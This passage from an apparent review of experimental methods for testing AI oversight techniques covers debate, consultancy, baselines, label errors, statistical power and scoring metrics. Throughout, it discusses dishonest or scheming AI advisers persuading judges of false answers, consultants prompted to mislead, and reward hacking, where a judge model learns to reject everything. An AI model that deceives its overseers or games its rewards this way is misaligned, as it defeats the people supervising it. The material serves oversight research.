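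Experimenters can still use a saturated dataset if they supervise an older model, plant flaws in the solutions or assign a debater the wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues defend this practice, but think methods that work on unsaturated datasets are more likely to work on future models. The alternative is to keep finding harder tasks, but models may soon saturate those too. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning.

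The research group Epoch AI suggests that makers of new benchmarks give up one of four familiar features: text-only questions, easy grading, short tasks and the superiority of human experts. In a test of oversight, giving up easy grading or expert superiority may leave the experimenters without ground truth. Adding images or lengthening the tasks avoids this problem, but makes the test more expensive to produce and takes up more of each judge's time.

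### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model has already been exposed to the test material, usually in its training data. It can undermine an oversight experiment even if the experimenters hide everything they intended to hide. QuALITY's texts include science fiction from Project Gutenberg and articles from *Slate*, all publicly available. An AI judge trained on one of these stories may remember the plot when it can't see the text. Its accuracy without debate will then be too high, and debate will seem to add less than it would for a judge that didn't know the story. If only the supervised model remembers the answer, it may be right without being able to explain why, and its arguments will be a poor test of how well the judge can follow real reasoning.

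Keeping the questions secret reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The competitions on the first version of ARC-AGI used the same 100 hidden tasks from 2020 to 2024. Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on those tasks, and each score could reveal a little about the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that some hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks may leak because testers have sent them to commercial AI services.

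With an AI judge on QuALITY, experimenters can at least check for the problem by asking the judge the questions without the story. A score well above 25% means the judge remembers the text or can guess from the options. Either way, the judge starts with an unintended advantage.

### Wrong labels

When the answer key is wrong, judges lose marks for correct verdicts. Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 solutions and is right on 700 when working alone and 730 with critiques, a true gain of 3 percentage points. If 5% of the labels are wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the judge's verdicts, the judge appears to score 68.0% alone and 70.7% with critiques. The measured gain is only slightly smaller, at 2.7 points.

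The distortion is much larger if the critiques are especially good at correcting the judge on mislabelled solutions. If 20 of the 30 extra correct verdicts fall there, the experiment counts those 20 as new mistakes and the other 10 as improvements, so a true gain of 3 points looks like a loss of 1 point. The opposite error occurs if the critic shares the key's mistakes, because it will lead the judge to agree with the key, and harm will look like improvement. If *g* is the gain on correctly labelled items and *m* the gain on mislabelled ones, each as a share of all items, the true gain is *g* + *m* but the measured gain is *g* − *m*. With 5% wrong labels, the two can differ by up to 10 points.

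There is evidence that strong models disagree with faulty keys in this systematic way. Liang Yue and Eric Vance tested 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, the exam collection that Bowman and colleagues used in 2022. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that the models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 69 disputed questions. These are only about 1% of the questions tested, but they could affect the result for a method that gains a point or two.

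An error rate of 5% is not unusually high. In an early review of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Epoch AI found errors in about 1 in 20 of the problems it rechecked and compared this rate with those of other major benchmarks. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI released an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Experimenters who report small gains should therefore have experts recheck the items on which the method changed the judge's verdict, without telling them which condition produced each verdict.

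### Problems that larger models don't solve

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wants tests that stay relevant as models improve. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, it asks for problems that are realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems, such as those that might arise when AI systems automate research and development. Larger models should do no better on these problems than smaller ones, or should do worse (flat or inverse scaling). AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this.

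The scaling requirement separates oversight problems from ordinary lack of ability. If each new model makes fewer errors of a certain kind, developers may not need an oversight method to address them. Errors that persist as models become more capable are more likely to come from what training rewards. Humanity's Last Exam does not meet this requirement, since newer models have done far better on it.

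Flat scaling alone doesn't make a task a fair test of oversight. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 tasks that people find easy and models sometimes fail, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. Most of the remaining errors involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. A person can count the mugs without help, so these tasks don't test the supervision of work that people can't evaluate. Wrong labels can also produce apparent inverse scaling. On a set of questions like the disputed MMLU items, a better model would score worse because it would disagree with the faulty answer key more often.

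AISI wants test environments in which the judge doesn't see all of an agent's actions, and a set of debate questions on which a dishonest system could hide its errors in arguments too complex to untangle efficiently. It also wants a benchmark for research advice, with evidence that scores don't simply rise with computing power and training on verifiable tasks. Research advice is a realistic example of what future supervisors will have to judge, but it is hard to score because a project can fail even when the advice was good.

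## What should an oversight method be compared with?

The choice of baseline, the condition with which experimenters compare an oversight method, can make the same result look like a success or a failure. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, gave weak AI judges 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which two stronger models disagreed and exactly one was right. On average, the judges scored 19.6% alone and 49.2% after a debate between the two models. That is more than double their score alone, but the debate also showed them which two answers were in contention, and choosing between those two at random would have scored about 50%.

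The table lists the main baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | What happens | What it means if the method does better |
|---|---|---|
| Direct labelling | The judge works without AI help | The help is useful as a whole, including any new information it contains |
| Random-side consultancy | One AI system argues for a randomly assigned answer | The method is safer than listening to one adviser who is wrong half the time |
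| Open consultancy | One AI system argues for the answer it chooses | The method improves on ordinary one-sided advice |
| Trust | The AI's own answer counts as the verdict | The judge adds something to what the AI already knows |
| Equal resources | The AI or the judge gets the same computation or time, used differently | The gain comes from the method and not from the extra resources |

### Direct labelling

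Every test needs to compare the oversight method with direct labelling, where a judge works alone, because a method that does worse than this makes supervision worse. But direct labelling can be easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that when only the AI can read a story, a judge working alone has less information than a judge who hears a debate about it. Almost any method that passes on relevant quotations will then look good. One remedy is to also compare the method with a judge who has read the story. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it would be strong evidence for debate if it matched such a judge, but that they had not found this.

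Direct labelling can also mean either solving a problem oneself or judging another model's solution without hearing any arguments about it. Elasky and colleagues measured separately how well their AI judges did each. In the running example, a non-programmer would either write the file function or say whether the finished code is correct. The score for judging a finished solution is the better baseline for a test of supervision, because an AI judge that supplies rewards in training also judges finished solutions.

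### Random-side consultancy

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed random-side consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model argues just as hard for false answers as for true ones. The consultant has a 50% chance of arguing for the right answer, so the judge starts from even odds, as in a debate.

Suppose an adviser picks the right answer to either-or questions 90% of the time, and a judge believes whatever the adviser says. Under open consultancy, where the adviser argues for the answer it picked, the judge scores 90%. Under random-side consultancy, where the experimenters assign the adviser's answer by tossing a coin, the same judge scores 50%. A debate that brings the judge to 75% is 25 points better than random-side consultancy but 15 points worse than open consultancy.

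The same calculation works for more discerning judges. Let *a* and *b* be the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong advice, respectively, and let *c* be the share of questions on which the adviser chooses correctly. Accuracy is *a*/2 + (1 − *b*)/2 under random-side consultancy and *c·a* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*) under open consultancy. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, people played the debaters and consultants, and judges scored 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy. Dishonest consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time, so the judges must have accepted about 88% of the honest consultants' answers. If the adviser chose correctly 90% of the time, judges with those acceptance rates would score about 85% under open consultancy, roughly the same as with debate.

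Nobody ran that version, and the judges might have behaved differently if they had known that the adviser was usually right. But the calculation shows why "debate beats consultancy" can be a weak result. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compare it to finding that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They consider this worth knowing but of little use for choosing between oversight methods.

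Random-side consultancy can be a weaker baseline than direct labelling. A gullible judge who would score 65% alone drops to 50% with a random-side consultant. An experiment that compares debate only with this consultancy could therefore show a large gain even if debate leaves the judge less accurate than working alone.

### Roger's case for open consultancy, and Khan's reply

Open consultancy is closer to how people use AI now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy, and in ordinary use nobody tells the model which answer to give.

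*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argued that researchers should use the open version of consultancy as their baseline. In Roger's proposal, developers train the adviser to be convincing. The adviser picks a side and justifies it, a non-expert estimates how likely that side is to be right, and the estimate becomes the adviser's reward. After training, the adviser's choice is the final answer, without the non-expert having to judge it.

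This is meant to work even if the adviser knows more than the judge and is trying to deceive them. Suppose the best argument for the true answer would make the judge 80% confident in it, and the best argument for the false answer would make the judge 70% confident in that one. An adviser trained to earn the highest reward will choose the true answer, whatever its other goals. Under random-side consultancy, the judge also accepts the 70% argument whenever the coin selects the false side, so they are right only half the time. They could do better only if they knew that a true answer would have come with a stronger argument.

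Roger also described situations in which open consultancy would beat debate. In one, the judge's reaction to each argument depends heavily on luck that the AI can't predict. If the strength of an argument is normally distributed with mean *ε* for the true side, mean −*ε* for the false side, and standard deviation *σ* for both, the true side wins a debate with probability Φ(√2·*ε*/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is only 56% when *σ* is ten times *ε*. An open consultant facing the same judge does best on average by choosing the true side every time. In another, the answer depends on a long calculation. A debater has little reason to work through it honestly, because the result may favour the opponent, but an open consultant can do the calculation before choosing a side.

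Akbir Khan, a debate researcher, replied that how convincing a judge finds an argument depends on the oversight method. A non-expert who saw only one argument might accept a plausible case that √3 is rational, or an equally plausible case that it is irrational. In a debate they see both and have to choose, and comparing the arguments helps them. Khan therefore saw no reason to assume that true answers are easier to argue for in consultancy. When they aren't, a scheming adviser can argue for the false answer every time, and even assigning the adviser a side at random would give better results.

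Roger answered that people should not consult AI about a question if they know the judge can't tell good arguments from bad ones on it. But Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable AIs, and thought that only experiments could show when the difference starts to matter. Some evidence supports Khan. Roger notes that RLHF closely resembles open consultancy, and in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment, the lone AI judge's rewards made the model less accurate, so the judge must have found some wrong solutions more convincing than right ones. A stronger judge might not have made this mistake.

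Another researcher who had used random-side consultancy defended it in the comments on Roger's post. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring, which leaves little room to detect differences between methods. Assigning the adviser's side at random makes it right only half the time, so an effect is easier to find. The researcher thought the fair comparison for open consultancy was a debate in which the AI also chooses its own answer. Roger accepted the random-side version as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work, but not for people deciding how best to use an AI they don't trust. The right baseline therefore depends on which of these purposes the experiment serves.

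Most experiments with open consultancy leave out the training that Roger proposed. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that this makes open consultancy an easier baseline to beat, but say that it is still hard to beat reliably.

### Taking the AI's answer on trust

Experimenters can also score the AI's own answers without a judge. If a method scores lower than this, anyone who only wants correct answers would get more of them by accepting the AI's answers directly.

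Jiang and colleagues' experiment shows why this comparison is useful. They proposed an alternative to debate in which two models look for the point on which they disagree, and either can adopt the other's answer. Judges were right on 62.1% of questions with this method, nearly 13 percentage points more than with debate. But the better model in each pair had been right on 64.6% of the same questions before any discussion. The same model was better on all three datasets, so a developer could probably have learned which to trust. When the models agreed, the judge GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method therefore relies almost entirely on the two models, which the researchers assume are cooperating honestly.

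Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to ranking methods by accuracy in this way. Because today's models are mostly truthful, the judge in their OpenTrust example would outscore most weak judges who try to evaluate the models' answers, yet it provides no oversight.

When the adviser is right 90% of the time, the judges in the calculation above score 85%, five points less than if they had trusted every answer. But they accept 88% of right answers and only 40% of wrong ones, so a model in training would get more reward for right answers than for wrong ones. If the judges trusted every answer, it would get the same reward for both. A method can therefore be less accurate than complete trust and still provide better rewards for training. This is why Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer to measure the agent score difference, the advantage an AI system gains with the judge by arguing for the true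 answer.

### Equal computation and equal time

A debate uses two AI systems and a consultancy uses one, so debate might do better only because it uses more computation. Elasky and colleagues tested this possibility on programming problems by giving the judge two consultants, who answered and argued independently. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. The second consultant raised the larger judge's score from 0.695 to 0.717, a change small enough to be due to chance, and lowered the smaller judge's from 0.694 to 0.638. Additional one-sided advice therefore did not help the judges as much as a critic did. The researchers did not repeat the test on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

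Jiang and colleagues found the opposite. Judges who read two independent consultancies scored 57.0% on average, almost eight points more than with debate, and did better in eight of the 12 combinations of models, judges and datasets. Letting the models argue with each other apparently lowered judges' scores in most combinations.

The extra computation could also be used to produce the AI's own answer. Bowman and colleagues, for example, let their model make 20 reasoned attempts at each question. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which using debate to improve a model's reasoning did no better than taking a majority vote among the same number of responses.

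Human judges' time is usually the scarce resource. Michael and colleagues let a lone consultant write twice as much per round as each debater, so that judges could receive the same amount of text. Judges decided when to stop, and took an average of 2.7 rounds in debates between people and 4.0 in consultancies, so debate did better with less of their attention. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, fixed the number of rounds at three and capped every transcript at 900 words. These limits make the conditions easier to compare, but researchers can't tell from the results whether one method would have let judges finish sooner.

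### Making the comparison sound

A good baseline is of little use if the two conditions differ in other ways. **Random assignment** prevents easier questions or better judges from ending up mainly in one condition. Michael and colleagues could not fully randomize because they began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and the group of participants changed in between. They checked their results with partial statistical controls, which can adjust only for differences that the researchers recorded.

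Comparing each person's **judgements before and after help** removes the effect of differences between judges. But the first answer may be a quick guess, whereas direct labelling should give the judge a fair chance to work the answer out. People may also stick to their first answer. Using a separate group for each condition avoids both problems but requires many more people. Recchia and colleagues combined the two designs by randomly dividing 192 people between conditions and asking everyone for a probability before and after they talked to the model. Comparing the changes between groups then shows what one form of help adds to another.

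**Order effects** arise because judges may favour whichever argument they read first or last. Khan and colleagues ran every AI-judged debate twice, with the debaters in opposite orders, and randomised the positions for human judges. Michael and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, which could give the answer away, so they showed the judge neither speech until both were ready. When the same people work in several conditions, experimenters need to vary the order of the conditions, or practice and fatigue will look like effects of the method.

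**Incentives** should reward judges for reporting what they believe. Michael and colleagues ranked judges by log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they extended the session. A judge who is 80% confident loses 0.32 points if right and 2.32 if wrong, so exaggerating confidence lowers the average score. The penalty for extending the session discouraged judges from continuing until they had seen most of the story. Judges in human consultancies averaged −1.24, below the −1 they would have scored by answering "50%" at the start and stopping.

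**Repeated items** let judges use what they remember. A person who judges a debate and later a consultancy about the same story may recall quotations from the debate, so both teams showed each judge a given story only once. AI judges don't have this problem if each judgement is made without memory of earlier ones, so experimenters can test every question under every condition.

Researchers should also design the baseline as carefully as the method. Elasky and colleagues originally instructed their AI judge to work through an example and to treat a model's defence of its own answer as biased. When they removed these and two other instructions, the judge's score under consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774 while its score under debate barely moved, so debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. If they had tried only the original instructions, about half of the reported benefit would have come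 from a badly instructed baseline.

### How many judgements are enough?

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two separate groups with true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of judgements needed in each group is approximately

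*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% takes 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 independent judgements per group. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% takes about 290, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

Experiments with people are often much smaller. Michael and colleagues' comparison of 84% with 74% used 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). With samples this small, a true gain of ten points would be significant only about half the time. A true gain of five points would be significant only if chance roughly doubled the measured gain, so significant results from small experiments tend to be overestimates.

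The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were not, because they used several questions per story and sometimes held more than one debate on a question. Khan and colleagues' 953 test judgements came from about 21 people. If each judge works in only one condition, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of judgements per person and *ρ* is the correlation between judgements by the same person. Recruiting more judges therefore helps more than collecting more judgements from the same people. If 25 people in each group make 50 judgements each, and the correlation is only 0.05, each group's 1,250 judgements carry as much information as about 360 independent ones.

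Judging the same items under both conditions can greatly reduce the number of items needed, because only those on which the verdict changes affect the result. Suppose a method corrects the judge on 10% of items and misleads it on 5%, a net gain of five points. About 470 items, each judged under both conditions, are then enough for 80% power. This paired design is practical with AI judges. Elasky and colleagues used it on 976 programming problems but had only 120 puzzles, and their estimate of a 14-point gain on the puzzles for one pair of models had a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 23 points.

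Statistical power matters just as much when an experiment shows no benefit. For the two pairs of models that did not benefit from debate, Elasky and colleagues calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting gains of 3.3 and 4.6 points, so they concluded only that debate gave these judges no gain larger than about three to five points.

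## Which measurements show that supervision has improved?

The sample sizes above apply when experimenters count a judge's correct verdicts. This count depends partly on how many of the judged answers were right, so it can rise without any improvement in supervision. Several other measures correct for this, but they sometimes rank judges differently.

### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

Suppose a model writes 100 functions, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, and a judge approves or rejects each one. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, sort verdicts like these into a two-by-two table, the confusion matrix. Here a true positive (TP) is a right answer that the judge approves, and a false negative (FN) is a right answer that the judge rejects. A false positive (FP) is a wrong answer that the judge approves, and a true negative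 (TN) is a wrong answer that the judge rejects. Then:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP)

Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. A judge who approves everything is 80% accurate, and a selective judge who approves 68 of the right answers and rejects 14 of the wrong ones is 82% accurate. Their accuracy is almost the same, even though the approve-all judge would give a model in training the same reward whatever it wrote. Their error rates differ much more. The approve-all judge has a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of 0%, while the selective judge's rates are 30% and 15%.

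*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports a real case of this problem in which most answers were wrong rather than right. The researchers trained a model to judge code and, in one diagnostic run, rewarded it only for agreeing with the reference verdict. Since 85% of the training programs deserved rejection, the model could get a high reward by rejecting everything. The training reward rose, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model's average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to below one, which suggests that it was learning to guess instead of checking. In the full training, most of the credit for a rejection depended on finding a valid input that broke the program.

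Accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight. A lenient judge who approves 78 of the 80 right answers but rejects only six of the 20 wrong ones makes 16 errors. The selective judge makes 18, so the lenient judge is more accurate. But the lenient judge approves eight more wrong answers while rejecting ten fewer right ones. If approving a wrong answer does more than 1.25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the selective judge is the better supervisor.

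Separate error rates also show where an improvement comes from. Elasky and colleagues found that, in the three pairs of models for which debate helped, it lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left the false negative rate about the same. The same gain in accuracy would have been less useful for training if it had come from approving more right answers.

### Single scores that reflect both errors

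Experimenters who want to rank methods usually need one number. Macro-F1 averages two scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers:

F1 for right answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

F1 for right answers is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of approved answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that the judge approves). F1 for wrong answers is the harmonic mean of the share of rejected answers that are wrong and the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. A judge who never rejects an answer scores zero on wrong answers, which lowers the average of the two F1 scores.

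The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right. For a judge who approves everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman handle this case by replacing the empty cells of the confusion matrix with a tiny number. As that number shrinks toward zero, the coefficient approaches 0, which is also the expected score of a judge who tosses a coin.

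| | Approve-all judge | Selective judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved, of 80 | 80 | 68 | 78 |
| Wrong answers rejected, of 20 | 0 | 14 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 30% | 70% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The selective judge ranks first on macro-F1 and MCC, while the lenient judge ranks first on accuracy. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because oversight methods can change how readily a judge approves answers, and accuracy would reward a judge who defaults to one verdict. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC for their 2026 training experiment because it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix and can reveal reward hacking whether the judge becomes too generous or too harsh. They treated a falling MCC during training as the sign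 of reward hacking.

Macro-F1 and MCC both depend on the mix of right and wrong answers as well as on the judge. If the selective judge kept the same error rates but 95 of the 100 answers were right, macro-F1 would fall from 0.75 to 0.61 and MCC from 0.50 to 0.31. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points out that researchers often choose macro-F1 to treat all classes equally, but that it still changes with how common each class is. Macro recall stays the same whatever the mix, as long as the judge's error rates do. With two classes, it is the average of the share of right answers approved and the share of wrong answers rejected, which is 0.775 for the selective judge. This stability is especially useful in training, where the share of right answers changes as the model learns.

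Papers also need to state which macro-F1 they use. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that two formulas share the name. One averages the F1 scores, as above, and the other computes F1 from averaged precision and averaged recall. For the selective judge the results are nearly identical, at 0.746 and 0.751, but in extreme cases they differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank judges differently.

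A judge's overall accuracy can stay nearly the same while its individual verdicts change. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges that use screenshots to decide whether an agent completed a computer task. Showing the judge a different selection of screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point but reversed 5–7% of verdicts, though some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs. The reversals mostly cancel out in the average, but they matter in training because each verdict becomes the reward for one attempt.

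### Measuring confidence

All the measures so far reduce the judge's opinion to approval or rejection. If judges give probabilities, experimenters can also check their calibration, meaning whether the answers they call 80% likely to be right are in fact right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the Brier score. If *p* is the judge's probability that an answer is right, and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

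Brier score = average of (*p* − *z*)²

Lower is better, and a judge who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

A judge who says "80%" about each of the 100 functions is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.16, despite being unable to tell good functions from bad ones. If the selective judge is completely certain of every verdict, the score is 0.18, which is worse. If the selective judge instead gives approved functions a 92% chance of being right and rejected ones a 46% chance, which match the actual shares, the score improves to 0.12. The Brier score therefore improves with both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, so experimenters who report it should also report one of the measures above.

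Jiang and colleagues use the same quantity to put an upper limit on how often an AI adviser chooses the wrong one of two answers. An adviser that chooses wrongly must have given the right answer a probability of at most one half, so its squared error on that question is at least one quarter. The error rate is therefore at most four times the average squared error, so an adviser with a Brier score of 0.05 is wrong at most 20% of the time. The bound is loose, and it covers only advisers that act on their stated beliefs, not those that report false probabilities.

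### Performance gap recovered

Performance gap recovered expresses an improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) gives the formula and credits it to work from 2023:

performance gap recovered = (result − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline)

In a sandwiching experiment, the baseline can be the score of people working alone and the ceiling the score of experts. On the exam questions in Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, people scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model's help, and the expert score was 90.0%, so people with the model recovered 55% of the gap. If the baseline is instead the model's best solo score of 65.6%, they recovered only 40%.

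The measure makes it easier to compare tasks of different difficulty, but it can make small improvements look large. The 45% that Kenton and colleagues report for debate training is 2.1 percentage points of a 4.7-point gap. When the gap is this narrow, a small error in any of the three scores changes the percentage a lot.

The share can also exceed 100%, because the ceiling is only the score of another system or group of people, which a method can beat. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports an experiment in which the weak model scored 11.4% on a mathematics test, the ceiling was 19.6% and the best new method reached 21.8%, or 127% of the gap. Researchers should therefore report the three scores along with the percentage.

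### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues presented their benchmark for oversight methods at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They designed its measure, the agent score difference, to apply to any oversight method and not to depend on how honest today's models are.

For each question with one true and one false answer, the experimenters run the oversight method twice. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and *t* is the probability that the judge then gives to it. In the other run the AI argues for the false answer, and *f* is the probability that the judge gives to that answer. If the AI's score is the logarithm of the probability it wins from the judge, then:

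agent score difference = log *t* − log *f*

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability *t* = 0.8 and a lying AI with probability *f* = 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The AI does better by telling the truth, so training on this score would favour honesty. If the difference is zero, the AI has no reason to prefer the truth, and if it is negative, the AI does better by lying. A judge who believes every answer has *t* = *f* = 1 and scores zero, even if the judge looks accurate because the AI's answers are usually correct.

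*t* and *f* generally don't add up to 1, because they come from different conversations. But when two copies of the same model debate by arguing at the same time, the judge sees the same pair of arguments whichever copy the experimenters are scoring, so *f* = 1 − *t*. The agent score difference is then log [*t* / (1 − *t*)], which increases with the judge's confidence in the truth.

The logarithmic score becomes infinite if the judge gives an answer zero probability, so the paper reports results using a version based on the Brier score. Its formula simplifies to 2(*t* − *f*), which ranges from −2 to 2. This version is more closely related to judge accuracy than the paper acknowledges. If experimenters assign the AI's side by coin toss, the judge's average probability for the true answer is (*t* + 1 − *f*)/2, which equals one half plus a quarter of the agent score difference, so both measures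 rank methods in the same order. The paper is right that random-side consultancy is a weak baseline, but changing the measure does not by itself change the comparison with debate.

The two measures diverge when the AI chooses its own side. With *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.6, the judge's average probability for the truth is 0.60 if the AI argues for the true answer half the time, and 0.76 if it does so 90% of the time. The agent score difference is 0.4 in both cases, because the judge tells honest arguments from dishonest ones equally well in each.

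### How the benchmark tracks capability

Researchers in earlier debate experiments rated debaters by how often they won, to test whether arguing for the truth remains an advantage as models become more persuasive. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replace these ratings with the expected agent score, which is the average of the AI's scores for the two sides, weighted by how often it would argue for each.

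If the AI picks a side at random, both sides count equally. The researchers instead assumed that it leans towards the side that scores better, and argues for the true answer with probability

*e*^(*D*/*β*) / (1 + *e*^(*D*/*β*))

where *D* is the agent score difference and *β* sets how much randomness remains. When *β* is close to zero, the AI always takes the better-scoring side, and when it is very large, the choice is a coin toss. With *β* = 1 and the logarithmic difference of 0.29, the AI would tell the truth 57% of the time.

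They then plot the agent score difference against the expected agent score, with one point for each AI system. An upward slope means that telling the truth gives a larger advantage to more persuasive systems, which is some reason to hope that the method will keep working.

For debate, however, part of this slope may come from how the scores are calculated. In a simultaneous debate with logarithmic scores and *β* = 1, the expected agent score is *t* log *t* + (1 − *t*) log (1 − *t*). This depends only on how certain the judge is, and it rises as the judge becomes more certain of either answer. When judges are usually right, greater certainty also raises the agent score difference, so the two measures tend to rise together even if the debaters' skill has no effect. A separate measure of skill, such as win rates against common opponents, would give a more independent test.

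### What the demonstration found

The researchers tried the benchmark on 100 grade-school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong answer to each, typically based on a conceptual mistake such as confusing "more" with "less". GPT-4o mini was the only judge. The five AI systems it judged were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one.

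They compared debate and consultancy with two simpler baselines. In the first, which they liken to supervised learning, the judge answered without hearing any argument, and the AI's score depended on whether the judge already agreed with it. In the second, which they call Propaganda and treat as a simplified form of RLHF, the judge read a single argument and could not ask questions. The third column below gives the average probability the judge assigned to the truth, calculated from each agent score difference with the coin-toss formula above. The last column gives the judge's own score when the AI leans towards the better-scoring side, and values closer to zero are better.

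| Method | Agent score difference | Average probability for the true answer | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.84 to 0.86 | −0.16 to −0.14 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.81 | −0.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 0.81 | −0.34 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.57 to 0.59 | −0.63 to −0.55 |

Debate came first in every version of the experiment. It made no significant difference whether debates had two or four turns, or whether the debaters spoke in sequence or simultaneously. But debate's lead over the judge working alone was only three to five percentage points of probability, on questions the judge could mostly answer already. The researchers describe the experiment as demonstrative and say that larger ones are needed for statistical significance.

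Judges did far worse with consultancy than on their own. The researchers think asking questions gave the consultant more opportunities to manipulate the judge, since a single argument without questions did no such damage. The prompts are another possible cause. The researchers told consultants that it did not matter whether their answer or arguments were correct, and to pursue "the sole goal of convincing" the judge. The prompt for debaters and for the single-argument condition asked for the strongest possible case but did not say that incorrect arguments were acceptable. The consultants may therefore have been more willing to mislead, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the questions.

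The agent score difference rose with the expected agent score in all four versions of debate. In consultancy, it rose in two versions and fell in the other two. Each trend is based on only five AI systems, so one unusual system could reverse it.

The benchmark's most serious limitation is that it relies on models that lie because they are told to, and may do it badly. Weak lies lower *f*, which raises the agent score difference even if the method is no better. If *t* is 0.8 and a weak liar gets a probability of 0.4 where a skilled one would get 0.6, the score doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. A high score therefore shows only that a method favours truth over the lies that current models tell on request. Another limitation is that a method that does well on questions with known answers may do worse on questions that nobody can check.

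### Costs, rare errors and side effects

None of these scores accounts for the time or computation needed to reach a verdict. In the pairs of models that benefited from debate, Elasky and colleagues found that judges who saw one critique and judges who saw a full debate agreed on 94–99% of verdicts. The two methods would show similar accuracy, but a developer who has to produce millions of rewards would choose the single critique because it takes less computation. Reporting the judge's time or the computation per verdict lets developers see this difference.

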